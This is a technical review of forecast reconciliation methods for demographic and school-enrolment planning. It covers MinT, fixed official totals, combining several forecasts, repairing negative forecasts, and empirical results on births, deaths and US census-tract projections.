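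The older high, medium and low variants cannot provide a variance. The UN's high and low variants added or subtracted half a child per woman in every country and period, with no probability attached.

In *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) suggest using an ARIMA model to estimate a range for a forecast that has none. They fit the model to past population density, express its 95% range as a percentage of its central forecast, and apply that percentage to the cohort-component forecast. For Estonia, the range is 8% either side of the forecast for 2030 and 42% either side for 2050, which implies typical errors of about 4% and 22%.

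This approach has a serious drawback for choosing weights. The borrowed range measures the uncertainty of a model that extrapolates totals, so it cannot reflect any accuracy the demographers gain from knowing ages and births. In the pupil example, using it would mean treating the demographers' forecast as no better than an extended trend. The borrowed ranges also differ from simulation-based ranges in ways that would change the weights. In Washington State, Swanson and Tayman's ranges were wider than another team's simulation-based ranges for Ferry County, which has about 7,500 people, and much narrower at 20 and 30 years for King County, which has about 2.7 million.

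When there is neither a record nor a range, the planner can ask the demographers for the typical error of each component, which is easier to judge than that of the total. The demographers expect 140 new entrants, 155 leavers and 5 net arrivals. If they put the typical errors at 10, 3 and 20 pupils, and the errors are independent, the variance of the total is 10² + 3² + 20² = 509, and almost four fifths of it comes from migration. They can also adjust these errors for local news. If the new estate in district B makes arrivals much harder to predict, they might raise the typical error for migration to 30. The variance then becomes 1,009, and the reconciled regional forecast rises from about 1,018 to 1,027.

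Expert judgement also needs to be checked against outcomes, because experts can share a mistaken view. Liu and Raftery report that fertility in high-fertility countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa, fell more slowly than experts had expected.

Published errors, ranges and judgement indicate the size of the demographers' errors, but not how they covary with the algorithm's. Suppose that 200 of the region's error variance of 600 and 200 of B's error variance of 300 come from the same cause, such as the possible closure of an employer in B. The covariance between the two errors is then 200. The correct reconciled forecasts are 1,017 for the region, 581 for A and 436 for B, whereas setting the covariance to zero gives 1,020, 590 and 430. The best way to estimate the covariance is to run the algorithm's rolling-origin test from the same dates as the demographic vintages, so that every demographic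 error has a matching set of district errors.

### Removing bias first

Even with an accurate $W$, reconciliation passes some of a biased forecast's error to the other series, as in the MinT example. The planner should therefore estimate the bias and remove it before reconciling.

The estimate of a forecast's bias is the average of its past errors, keeping their signs. The standard error of this estimate is the typical error divided by the square root of the number of independent errors. With five independent vintages and a typical error of 24 pupils, it is about 11, so an average error of 30 pupils is good evidence of bias but an average of 10 is not. Vintages that all missed the same turning point count as little more than one independent error.

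Correcting a forecast for the previous forecast's error can make it much worse, as the US projections for the under-fives show. The first set was 14% too low. Scaling up the second set to compensate would have left it 59% too high instead of 36%. Correcting the third set for the second set's error would have helped, leaving it 10% too low instead of 22% too high. Smith and Tayman conclude that the direction of error for the youngest and oldest groups cannot generally be predicted, because it depends on whether birth and death rates change faster or slower than expected.

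Corrections are safest when the cause of the error is known and will last, as with the pupils who travel in from outside the region every year. If the only evidence is a run of errors in one direction, a partial correction is safer.

Li and colleagues subtract each series' average error before calculating the variances in $W$, while Wang and colleagues do not. Subtracting it is a mistake if the bias remains in the forecast. Suppose the regional forecast has a variance of 600 around a bias of 20 pupils, so its average squared error is 600 + 20² = 1,000. A planner should use 600 if the bias has been corrected and 1,000 if it has not. Using 1,000 raises the region's share of the gap from 33% to 45% and so gives the biased forecast less weight.

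### When W itself is uncertain

Errors in $W$ become errors in the weights. Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes (2021), in *Stochastic coherency in forecast reconciliation*, studied this effect in simulations and in accident and emergency admissions at a UK hospital. Reconciliation made the forecasts more accurate on average but made their errors more variable. They suggest that some users may prefer steadier errors, as a hospital that has to staff every shift might.

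A regression shows how uncertain the weights are. Møller, Nystrup and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that the MinT weights are the coefficients from regressing the bottom-level forecast errors on the gaps. For district A in the example, this means

$$
\text{A's forecast}_t-\text{A's outcome}_t=g_A\times\text{gap}_t+\text{noise}_t ,
$$

where $g_A$ is the share of the gap to take off A. Like any regression coefficient, it has a standard error, which with the example's variances is $0.5/\sqrt T$. After ten years of records, the estimate of one half comes with a standard error of 0.16. The data are then compatible with taking anything from 11 to 49 pupils off A's forecast, and it would take 100 years of records to narrow that to between 24 and 36.

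Larger hierarchies make the problem worse, because each bottom series needs a coefficient for every sum. With 90 bottom series and 10 sums, there are 900 coefficients. With ten years of data, the ten coefficients for each series could fit its past errors perfectly, but this would not show how well they predict the next error. Møller and colleagues show that shrinkage amounts to adding prior beliefs to this regression, and that including the uncertainty of the weights improves the estimate of the size of the reconciled errors.

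Carrara and colleagues' method, which treats $W$ as uncertain, addresses the same problem but improves only the ranges. In tests with short training periods on monthly overnight stays in Switzerland's 26 cantons, MinT's nominal 95% ranges contained the outcome 83% of the time, compared with 88% for the new method. For quarterly Australian tourism data with 25 past observations, the figures were 86% and 91%. When Carrara and colleagues replaced the distribution of $W$ with its single most likely value, the ranges became too narrow again, so the gain comes from allowing for the uncertainty. The new ranges still contained the outcome less than 95% of the time in both tests.

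Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, change the forecasts as well. They resample the past errors 5,000 times to find a plausible interval for every entry in the inverse of $W$. They then choose the $G$ that gives the smallest past errors under the least favourable matrix within those intervals. The table shows the percentage by which this method and MinT each reduced the average absolute error of the unadjusted forecasts.

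| Data | Level | MinT | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian births | Total | 0.1 | 7.7 |
| | States | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Australian tourism | Total | 33.7 | 48.2 |
| | Zones | 43.2 | 15.7 |
| Walmart sales | Total | 3.4 | 19.0 |
| | Stores | 13.2 | 25.9 |
| Swiss electricity | Total | −11.0 | 11.2 |
| | Meters | −2.3 | −3.6 |

The method improved the total in all four datasets, but in tourism it lost much of MinT's gain at the lowest level. Aikawa and colleagues suggest that MinT's estimate of $W$ was already good there, so the method did not need to guard against a bad one. Each result also comes from a single test period, so it is sensitive to what happened in those years. The births result, the closest to a demographic planner's problem, needs particular care. Australia has eight states and territories, but the hierarchy has nine state-level series, one of them labelled AUS.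 If that is the national figure, the total includes every birth twice.

One very bad forecast can also disturb all the others, a weakness that Wang and colleagues address. MinT penalises the square of each adjustment, so it tends to make many small changes rather than one large one. Their method can penalise the absolute size instead. Suppose the forecast for one school is 60 pupils too high, while its district and region have accurate forecasts. Lowering the school's forecast by 60 makes everything add up and gives a penalty of 60. Raising the district and the region by 60 each gives a penalty of 120. The absolute penalty therefore puts the whole correction on the school, while the squared penalty spreads it over all three.

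In the Australian tourism data, with exponential smoothing as the base, absolute penalties with equal weights reduced the error over one to twelve months by 1.7% for the country and 5.1% for its regions. MinT with shrinkage was much better one month ahead, reducing the national error by 6.3% and the regional error by 11.4%, but over the full year it made the national forecast worse and barely changed the regional ones. The absolute penalty was more accurate at longer horizons and needed no estimate of $W$, but it was one of 15 combinations of penalty and weights compared.

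Combining absolute penalties with estimated variances is a poor choice for a planner with a good demographic total. Dividing each adjustment by its typical error gives the series with the largest typical error the smallest penalty for a given change. In a big hierarchy that series is usually the total, because it is the largest number. In the tourism data, this version gave almost exactly the bottom-up forecasts. With one region and two districts, equal weights do not help either, because every way of splitting the 60 pupils gives the same penalty and the method has no unique answer.

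## Fixed official totals and several forecasts for one series

MinT assumes that each series has exactly one forecast and that every forecast can be adjusted. These assumptions often don't hold in planning. A ministry may publish a regional total that lower-level planners cannot change, or a region may have two forecasts while its villages have none.

### Keeping an official total unchanged

Suppose the ministry adopts the demographers' 1,000 as the official figure and allocates teachers on that basis. MinT's 1,020 is then no use for the budget. Controlling would respect the official figure but ignore how reliable each district's forecast is. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts*, keep the weighted least-squares adjustment and add one requirement, that certain chosen forecasts do not move. They call these forecasts *immutable*. If $u$ stands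 for the immutable series, the problem is

$$
\min_{\tilde y}\ (\hat y-\tilde y)'\,W^{-1}(\hat y-\tilde y)\quad\text{subject to } C\tilde y=0,\ \ \tilde u=\hat u .
$$

With the region fixed at 1,000 pupils, B's reconciled forecast must be 1,000 minus A's, so only A's needs to be calculated, from two estimates. A's own forecast is 620, with a variance of 900. The official total minus B's forecast is 560, with the same variance as B's forecast, 300, because the method treats the total as exact. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives 620 a quarter of the weight and 560 three quarters, so A gets 575 pupils and B gets 425. This splits the 60-pupil gap between A and B in proportion to their forecast variances, 900 to 300.

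MinT would give the same answer if the region's error variance were zero. Ordinary controlling is also a special case, in which the districts' variances are proportional to their forecasts. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) proves that, as the weight on the total grows, least-squares reconciliation under its weighting scheme converges to top-down forecasting with forecast shares.

The fixed figures can come from different levels, but none can be determined by the others. A planner can fix the region and district A, and B then follows by subtraction. The planner cannot fix the region, A and B together because 620 and 440 do not add up to 1,000. In the grouped version with age bands, the planner could fix the region, district A and the infant total, but not district B as well.

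Zhang and colleagues prove that the method keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased, which scaling by shares does not guarantee. But this requires the official total to be unbiased too. If that total is 30 pupils too low on average, the reconciled districts are together 30 too low, 22.5 in A and 7.5 in B. If MinT can adjust the total, the districts are together only 20 too low.

The next table shows how much fixing the total reduces accuracy when the total contains error. It gives the sum of the three error variances when the official total is exact and when it has the variance of 600 assumed so far.

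| Method | Region, A, B | Total is exact | Total has variance 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinT, total free to move | 1,020, 590, 430 | 667 | 1,100 |
| Total fixed, gap shared by variance | 1,000, 575, 425 | 450 | 1,425 |
| Controlling | 1,000, 585, 415 | 515 | 1,424 |

Fixing the total is the better choice when its error variance is below about 240, a typical error of 15 pupils. The demographers' typical error is 24, so fixing the total reduces accuracy here. It also removes the advantage of sharing by variance over controlling. Part of the gap between the total and the sum of the district forecasts comes from error in the total, so a split based only on the districts' variances takes too much off A. With the total still fixed at 1,000, the best split would be 580 and 420, and the two methods miss it by similar amounts in opposite directions.

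A planner who must publish 1,000 can still privately run the reconciliation without fixing the total, to see how far the other forecasts would move the official figure. Here they would move it by 20 pupils, a difference the planner could reasonably raise with the ministry.

### When fixing a forecast improves accuracy

Planners sometimes fix a forecast because they trust it more than their estimate of $W$. Zhang and colleagues tested this on daily Wikipedia page views for articles about social networks, a grouped hierarchy of 1,041 series. In the first of two runs, exponential smoothing produced all the base forecasts. Reconciling with the total left free raised the total's typical error from 12,210 views to 15,434 with weights from each series' error variance, and to 25,268 with MinT with shrinkage. With variance weights, the average error across the main levels was 7% lower than without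 reconciliation when the total was fixed, and 12% higher when it was free. Even with the total fixed, MinT's average error was 19% higher than that of the unadjusted forecasts.

The second run kept exponential smoothing for the total and used ARIMA for all the other series, which made the base forecasts worse at most levels. Reconciling with the total fixed cut the average error by 29% with variance weights and by 27% with MinT. When the total was free to change, variance weights raised the error by 29% and MinT raised it by 11%. This run is closer to the situation of a planner who has a good demographic total but weaker local forecasts.

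Their other test gave partly opposite results. An online retailer in China needed sales forecasts for 1,905 food items during eight promotions. Zhang and colleagues held the forecasts fixed for the total, the items that rarely sell and the items with more than a year of data. The table gives errors relative to those of a simple benchmark forecast. The weights come from error variances in past promotions.

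| Series | Unadjusted | All free to move | Some fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (fixed) | 2.94 | 2.75 | 2.94 |
| Subcategories | 2.66 | 2.39 | 2.43 |
| Newer items | 2.04 | 1.86 | 1.97 |
| Items that rarely sell (fixed) | 0.11 | 1.52 | 0.11 |
| Items with over a year of data (fixed) | 1.08 | 1.58 | 1.08 |

Here the item forecasts contained information that the forecast of the total lacked, so fixing the total gave up a 6% improvement. Fixing the forecasts for rarely sold items was clearly right, because they were near zero and nearly correct, and any share of a large gap would have made them worse. Likewise, the forecast for a hamlet with one birth every few years should stay fixed while the towns' forecasts are adjusted to close the gap.

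Zhang and colleagues chose the fixed series by judgement. *Coherent forecasts for tourism demand with automated immutability constraints* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers two automatic ways to choose them. One groups similar series into clusters and picks fixed series spread across the levels, and the other selects them as part of a penalised optimisation. The paper reports better accuracy in simulations and two applications. These methods are for planners who fix forecasts to gain accuracy, whereas a planner with an official total has no choice about which series to fix.

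### Two forecasts for the same region

Now suppose that reconciliation can adjust the total again. The region also has an algorithmic forecast of 1,060 pupils, with an error variance of 1,200, from a machine-learning model trained on the enrolments of many regions. The region now has two forecasts and each district has one.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, handle this by treating every forecast as a noisy reading of the series it refers to. A matrix $K$ records which series that is:

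$$
\begin{bmatrix}1000\\1060\\620\\440\end{bmatrix}
=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{K}
\begin{bmatrix}\text{Region}\\ \text{A}\\ \text{B}\end{bmatrix}+\text{errors}.
$$

A source that has no forecast for a series simply has no row for it, so the demographers do not need to forecast the districts. Each series needs at least one forecast from somewhere. $W$ is now the covariance matrix of all four errors, and the method finds the numbers that add up and lie closest to the four forecasts:

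$$
\min_y\ (\hat y-Ky)'\,W^{-1}(\hat y-Ky)\quad\text{subject to } Cy=0 .
$$

The solution splits into two calculations. One combines the forecasts into a single figure for each series and works out the error covariance of those figures:

$$
\hat y_c=W_cK'W^{-1}\hat y,\qquad W_c=(K'W^{-1}K)^{-1}.
$$

The other reconciles the combined figures with the usual formula, using $W_c$ in place of $W$:

$$
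\tilde y=\hat y_c-W_cC'(CW_cC')^{-1}C\hat y_c .
$$

If all four errors are independent, the demographers' 1,000 gets two thirds of the weight and the model's 1,060 gets one third. The combined regional forecast is 1,020, with a variance of 400. The gap is now 40, with a variance of 400 + 900 + 300 = 1,600. The region therefore takes a quarter of the gap, A nine sixteenths and B three sixteenths, giving 1,030 for the region, 597.5 for A and 432.5 for B. The region's error variance is 300, down from 400 under MinT with three forecasts.

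Independence is doubtful, though, because the new model learns from past enrolments, as the district forecasts do. Suppose its error has a covariance of 600 with A's error and 200 with B's. The same formulas then give 1,022.5 for the region, 591.9 for A and 430.6 for B, and the region's variance is 375, only slightly lower than before. A planner who assumed independence would publish 1,030, whose true variance is 400, no better than without the extra forecast. In the extreme case, the new forecast extends the region's own trend line. Its error is then the sum of the two district errors, and the right answer goes back to 1,020. The model's 1,060 does little to confirm the district forecasts because it is largely based on the same evidence.

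### Why not average first and reconcile afterwards?

Many forecasters would average the two regional forecasts and then reconcile. With independent errors, this gives the same answer as the joint method. More generally, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo show that the two agree when errors are uncorrelated across series, even if different forecasts of the same series have related errors. When errors are correlated across series, averaging first ignores information in the other series. In the correlated case above, averaging and then applying MinT gives a regional forecast of 1,025 with a variance of 383, while the joint method gives 1,022.5 with a slightly lower variance of 375.

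Reconciling each source's forecasts before averaging them is impossible here because the demographers have no district forecasts. This order also requires the same averaging weights for every series, or the averages stop adding up.

The joint method needs a larger covariance matrix. Two sources that each forecast 100 series produce 200 forecasts, which have 20,100 variances and covariances. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo recommend keeping the covariances within each source and setting those between sources to zero, which cuts the number to 10,100. This is a sensible start for a demographer and an algorithm, although an unexpected factory closure would still cause errors in both sets of forecasts.

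In their simulations of a seven-series hierarchy with 4, 10 or 20 sources, this version was the most accurate in 51 of 54 settings when every source forecast every series, and in 50 of 54 when some forecasts were missing. Its margin over the best simple alternative was often slim. In one setting with ten sources and missing forecasts, its error was 5.9% lower than that of a plain average, compared with 5.5% lower for a plain average followed by reconciliation. Averaging with estimated variance weights and then reconciling gave an error 28% higher than the plain average, so such weights can greatly reduce accuracy when sources forecast only occasionally.

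Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also forecast Australian electricity generation up to seven days ahead with three automatic methods. The figures are changes in average absolute error relative to a plain average of the three forecasts, so negative values mean lower error.

| Method | Change in error, % |
|---|---|
| Best single method | +3.3 |
| Best single method, then MinT | +2.4 |
| Plain average, then reconciliation | −0.7 |
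| Variance-weighted average, then reconciliation | −1.2 |
| Joint method | −1.6 |

Most of the improvement over a single method came simply from using several forecasts. For most of the series, the joint method did not differ significantly from the plain average. All three methods used the same past data. A demographic forecast draws on births and ages, so it should add more than a third extrapolation does, but this experiment cannot show how much more.

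### Outside forecasts for some totals only

The joint method requires at least one forecast of every series. A county may have demographic forecasts of total deaths and of deaths of people over 75 but nothing for its 200 villages. Hollyman and colleagues designed their procedure for such cases. It accepts outside forecasts for any subset of the series, including several for the same series.

The forecaster starts with the cautious long-run model mentioned earlier as a baseline, which also supplies a covariance matrix for the bottom series. To keep that matrix manageable, the model ties each series to a few totals, such as the regional one, and adds variation specific to that series. Suppose the baseline gives 620 pupils for A and 440 for B, with variances of 900 and 300 and a covariance of 300, because the two districts tend to grow together. The baseline total is 1,060, with a variance of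 900 + 300 + 2 × 300 = 1,800.

The next step spreads the outside total over the districts. If $\bar b_i$ is the baseline forecast for district $i$, $\bar T$ the baseline total and $\hat T$ the outside total, the revised forecast is

$$
\bar b_i+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(b_i,T)}{\operatorname{var}(T)}\,(\hat T-\bar T).
$$

A's covariance with the total is 900 + 300 = 1,200, so A takes two thirds of the 60-pupil reduction and falls to 580, while B falls to 420. The immutable method would give the same result with these variances and covariance.

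Hollyman and colleagues then decide how much of this revision to keep. The Bayesian literature they draw on uses a trust parameter $\rho$, from 0 to 1, for the share of the outside revision to adopt. At $\rho=\tfrac12$ the total would be 1,030, with 600 pupils in A and 430 in B. They instead set $\rho$ to 1 at this stage and leave the discounting to a final regression, which estimates from errors on new data how much weight to give each spread forecast. The weights start at zero, as if the outside forecasts added nothing to the baseline, and can change over time. Because data for single villages are noisy, the regression can also pool evidence across villages, so that the record of the county total across all 200 helps to set the weight in each.

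An outside forecast for one district can revise the forecast for another. If someone with local knowledge forecast 590 pupils for A instead of 620, the covariance would also lower B's forecast by 10. Hollyman and colleagues exclude these effects because correlations estimated from noisy series are unreliable. They forecast each bottom series using only forecasts of that series and of the totals that contain it. This also lets them split a large hierarchy, reconciling the upper levels first and then each branch separately. One of their datasets has about 42,000 daily series.

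The cautious starting point has a drawback for annual data. Five past vintages of a demographic forecast are too little evidence for the regression to move its weights far from zero, so the result will stay near the baseline. A planner with good reason to trust the demographers should choose starting weights that reflect that trust.

### Favouring one level

Some planners care more about one level of the hierarchy than the others, and MinT cannot take that preference into account. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, by Nugteren, Abolghasemi and co-authors, builds this preference into the forecasting models.

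One approach estimates the parameters of all the series together. A shared prior distribution pulls the parameters of related series towards each other, so the estimates for a district with a short or noisy record also draw on data from its neighbours and its region. A penalty discourages gaps between the sum of the parts' fitted values and the fitted total. The user sets its strictness through a standard deviation. With a value of 5 pupils, the penalty treats gaps beyond about 15 as very unlikely. The user can also give one level more influence over the estimates, for example if its data are better or the main decision depends on it.

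Because the penalty acts while the models are fitted, the method needs no covariance matrix of forecast errors for longer horizons. Hollyman and colleagues instead combine existing forecasts. Nugteren and co-authors report better accuracy on simulated data and on Australian tourism data.

The method has two drawbacks for a planner with an official total. Its penalty is soft, so the forecasts may still miss the total by a few pupils, and a budget that must balance exactly needs a further reconciliation. It also works by fitting statistical models to the series, but a published cohort-component figure is a finished number with no parameters to fit. The method therefore suits an office that builds all its own models. An office that receives forecasts from elsewhere can use Hollyman and colleagues' procedure instead.

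### Repairing negative forecasts

All the linear methods can produce negative forecasts for small series. Suppose the region has a third district, C, with a forecast of 8 pupils. The gap is now 68, and OLS moves each of the four forecasts by 17. That gives 1,017 for the region, 603 for A, 423 for B and −9 for C.

The simplest repair sets the negative figure to zero and adds up again, which makes the region 603 + 423 = 1,026. A constrained optimiser finds the closest set of numbers that adds up and contains no negatives. It sets C to zero and shares out the remaining gap of 60 again, giving 1,020 for the region, 600 for A and 420 for B. The simple repair can only raise totals, so the additions may become noticeable in a county with dozens of tiny villages. It also changes a fixed official total. If the region must stay at 1,000, the planner should set C to zero and reconcile A and B to 1,000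 again.

*Enhancements in cross-temporal forecast reconciliation, with an application to solar irradiance forecasts* (2022) found the shortcut about as accurate as the optimiser. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) used it to save computing time, which matters when thousands of simulated draws need repair.

Negative figures can also come from the base forecasts. In the experiments of *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021), automatic exponential smoothing produced at least one negative base forecast in 114 of 132 rounds. Ruling out negatives during reconciliation improved accuracy slightly, mostly for bottom series with many zeros. When some series are fixed, Zhang and colleagues advise removing negative base forecasts beforehand, because their method leaves fixed forecasts unchanged, even negative ones. Two fixed figures can also conflict. If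 the region is fixed at 1,000 and A at 1,010, B must be −10.

Frequent negative forecasts usually mean that the weights are wrong. Equal weights are a poor choice for series that differ so much in size. With variances proportional to the forecasts, C would lose about a quarter of a pupil. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* proves that with such weights positive base forecasts always stay positive, provided that no series enters more than one sum. A region with one layer of districts meets that condition, but a hierarchy with schools below the districts does not. In the Chinese retailer's data, ruling out negatives cut the subcategories' error under equal weights from 273 to 49, still far above the unadjusted forecasts' 2.7.

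Fractions are also a problem when counts are very small, since 0.4 of a pupil is as impossible as −9 pupils. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) considers only non-negative whole numbers that add up, and chooses the set with the smallest weighted absolute changes from the base forecasts. Reliable forecasts get heavier weights and so change less. For one region with a few districts, rounding the running totals in a spreadsheet gives much the same result, but the integer search also works when the same villages must add up by both area and age.

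## Evidence from births, deaths and local populations

Statisticians have tested least-squares reconciliation on births and deaths using the same kind of model at every level of the hierarchy. Demographers have combined forecasts from different methods to project local populations, but they did so by controlling (adjusting the local forecasts to add up to the total), which ignores how reliable each forecast is. A planner with a demographic total and algorithmic district forecasts has to draw on both sets of results.

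### Infant mortality in the Australian states

*Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels* (Shang, 2016) uses yearly Australian data from 1933 to 2003. The hierarchy has 27 series: the national rate, the rates for boys and girls, the rates for eight states and territories, and the rates for the 16 combinations of state and sex. As with enrolment rates, the summing matrix contains population shares instead of ones. These are each group's share of the babies at risk, which Shang also had to forecast. An automatic ARIMA procedure produced all the base forecasts. The rolling-origin test began with the data up to 1983 and gave 20 forecasts one year ahead but only one 20 years ahead.

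The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the average absolute error of the unadjusted forecasts, averaged over horizons from one to 20 years. A minus sign means the error grew. WLS here uses the variance of each model's residuals.

| Level | Bottom-up | OLS | WLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −72 | 15 | −16 |
| Boys and girls | −69 | 15 | −14 |
| States | −17 | 16 | 26 |
| States by sex | 0 | 26 | 34 |

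Local forecasts improved most in accuracy, and they improved more at longer horizons. One year ahead, WLS cut the error by 7% for forecasts by state and 15% for forecasts by state and sex. Ten years ahead, the reductions were 22% and 32%.

Much of this gain came from correcting bias. The unadjusted forecasts for states by sex were off by an average of 3.1 deaths per 1,000 babies. On average they were 2.7 too high, because infant mortality fell faster than the models predicted. The national forecast was only about 0.6 too high. WLS pulled the local forecasts towards the national one, which cut their average excess to 1.6. It also carried some of the local bias into the national forecast, making it less accurate by raising its excess to about 0.7.

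The averages also don't show where the improvement happened. When Shang plotted the 20-year forecasts, the Northern Territory was the only state or territory whose OLS forecast visibly differed from its base forecast. It has about 1% of Australia's population but an eighth of the weight in the state average. A planner who sees a similar improvement in an average across districts could find that nearly all of it came from one tiny district.

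When Shang replaced the forecast shares with the actual ones, the error of the national OLS forecast fell by 27%, while the errors for the states barely changed. Reconciling rates therefore also requires good population forecasts, particularly for the top of the hierarchy.

Reconciliation helped less with the forecast ranges. Shang scored 80% ranges with a measure that rewards narrow ranges and penalises outcomes that fall outside them. The unadjusted ranges scored best for the country, the sexes and the states, and the reconciled ones only for the states by sex. Shang suspects that errors in the forecast shares caused this.

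### Fertility by region and birthplace

Yang, Shang and Raymer (2024), in *Forecasting Australian fertility by age, region, and birthplace*, used a much larger hierarchy. They split birth rates for women aged 15 to 49 between 1981 and 2011 by 47 areas and 19 birthplaces. Counting the country, 11 regions and 47 areas for each birthplace gives 1,121 series, each of which is a curve of rates by age.

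Their forecasting method describes each year's curve as an average curve plus a few typical shapes, and extrapolates the weight on each shape. They fitted it to each population alone, and also to related populations together, such as all the areas of a region. They then reconciled the forecasts separately across areas for women born in the same place and across birthplaces for women living in the same area. The first forecasts used data up to 2001 and ran ten years ahead.

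MinT generally gave the most accurate point forecasts, and fitting related populations together also helped. Reconciling across areas worked better than reconciling across birthplaces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a few very small groups, such as women born in sub-Saharan Africa, whose births vary a lot from year to year. As in Shang's study, reconciliation did not always improve the forecast ranges. Yang and colleagues present the errors only as charts, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

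Yang and colleagues interpolated 31 annual curves from births recorded in five-year age groups over five-year periods. Interpolated years follow one another smoothly, which makes short-term forecasting easier for every method, and six five-year periods provide much less independent evidence than 31 separately observed years would. For long horizons, Yang and colleagues consider assumptions about future fertility as important as extrapolation.

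### Annual and monthly deaths in the United States

Li, Zhou and Pitt reconciled forecasts across time periods instead of areas. They forecast US death rates at every age from 20 to 90. Using data from 1999 to 2019, they fitted one Lee–Carter model to annual rates and another to monthly deaths. At each age they reconciled the annual forecast with the twelve monthly ones, using one error variance for the annual forecast and another shared by the monthly forecasts.

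For comparison, they built a joint model that links both kinds of data to a single hidden monthly index of mortality. The table gives average percentage errors across ages for the target years 2015 to 2019. The forecasters had monthly data up to the end of February, and "one year ahead" means the year then in progress.

| Forecast | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
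| Annual model | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Monthly model, added up | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| The two reconciled | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Joint model, months added up | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

At every horizon, the reconciled forecast was more accurate than both of the forecasts it combined, with errors 3 to 8% below those of the better one. At horizons of three years or more, the joint model was more accurate still. Reconciling the joint model's own annual and monthly forecasts helped little, and five years ahead it raised the error from 6.8% to 7.5%. Those two forecasts already shared their information, so reconciliation had little left to combine.

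Reconciliation can make a good forecast worse. By the end of October, ten months of deaths were known, and adding them to the forecasts for November and December gave an error of 2.4% for the current year. The annual model could not use the new months and still had an error of 5.2%. Reconciling the two gave an error of 3.7%.

This happened because Li, Zhou and Pitt estimated the weights from forecasts made before each year began, when the monthly model had no data from that year, and then reused them in October. By then, the weights gave the annual forecast too much influence. A planner who estimates weights from spring forecasts and reuses them after the autumn school census would make the same mistake.

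The reconciled ranges were also much narrower than the joint model's at ages 60 and 70, the two ages the paper plots. Li, Zhou and Pitt warn against reading this as greater accuracy, because their separate models treat the estimated mortality index as if it were known exactly, and averaging the annual and monthly forecasts narrows the ranges further.

Deaths can also be split by cause. Li, Zhou and Pitt cite a 2019 paper by Li, Li, Lu and Panagiotelis, which reconciled forecasts for each cause with a forecast of all deaths and improved accuracy at both levels.

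### What carries over to mixed sources

All the forecasts in these tests extrapolate past births or deaths. Reconciliation helped most where a model fitted to a small, noisy series had forecast badly, as in the Northern Territory. Reconciling small-district forecasts with a demographic forecast of their total should bring the same benefit, because it requires only that the forecast of the total be more reliable than those of the districts.

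The tests are a poorer guide to how much the total itself would gain, because errors tend to be correlated when the same method forecasts every level. In the pupil example, the region's error was independent of the districts' errors, and MinT cut the variance of the region's error from 600 to 400. If the regional forecast had instead come from the same algorithm as the district forecasts, and its error had a covariance of 375 with A's error and 125 with B's, MinT would have cut that variance only from 600 to 588. District A's variance would still have fallen from 900 to 555. If a demographic total rests on different information from the series-level forecasts, it could gain more than the national forecasts did in Australia.

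However, Shang and Yang et al. could calculate error variances from their models' residuals. A planner's weights for a published demographic total will be rougher, and WLS made Shang's national forecast worse even with 50 years of data.

### Controlling 65,221 census tracts

The largest test of controlling comes from the United States. In *The Accuracy of Hamilton–Perry Population Projections for Census Tracts*, Baker, Swanson and Tayman (2021) used only the 1990 and 2000 censuses to project the 2010 population of 65,221 census tracts by age and sex, then compared the results with the 2010 census.

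The *Hamilton–Perry method* is a simplified cohort-component method that needs no data on births, deaths or migration, which are often missing for small areas. In 1990 the United States had 18.35 million children under five, and in 2000 it had 20.53 million children aged 10 to 14. These are the same children ten years later, plus migrants and minus deaths, and the ratio of the second count to the first is 1.118. Multiplying the 19.18 million under-fives of 2000 by this ratio gives a projection of 21.45 million children aged 10 to 14 in 2010. For children born since the last census, the method uses the ratio of children to adults of parental age.

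The census counted 20.68 million, so the projection was 3.7% too high. The ratios for all nine age groups from 10 to 54 were higher in the 1990s than in the 2000s, so projections that reused the 1990s ratios tended to be too high.

Baker and colleagues applied the method separately to men and women in every tract. They then made a second set of projections by adjusting the first to match a total for each tract. They extrapolated this total linearly, so if a tract grew by 1,000 people in the 1990s, they added another 1,000 for the 2000s.

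The table gives results for males, in percent. A positive bias means the projections were too high, and the average error ignores the sign. The last two columns use MAPE-R, which rescales the errors so that a few very large ones count for less.

| Males | Bias, before | Bias, after | Average error, before | Average error, after | MAPE-R, before | MAPE-R, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 23.7 | 14.6 | 37.9 | 30.5 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
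| 25 to 29 | 26.0 | 15.1 | 42.4 | 32.4 | 21.7 | 21.8 |
| 50 to 54 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 21.9 | 18.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| 85 and over | 12.5 | 1.9 | 50.7 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 27.8 |
| All ages | 13.7 | −6.1 | 20.8 | 15.9 | 8.4 | 10.3 |

Controlling cut the average error for males of all ages from 20.8% to 15.9%, and reduced it in all 18 age groups. But MAPE-R rose from 8.4% to 10.3% overall, and in 16 of the 18 age groups. Controlling therefore prevented some very large errors but made the projection for a typical tract slightly worse.

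Baker and colleagues trace the high averages to extreme errors in under 1% of the tracts. If the error were 12% in 99 of 100 tracts and 900% in the other, the average error would be about 21%.

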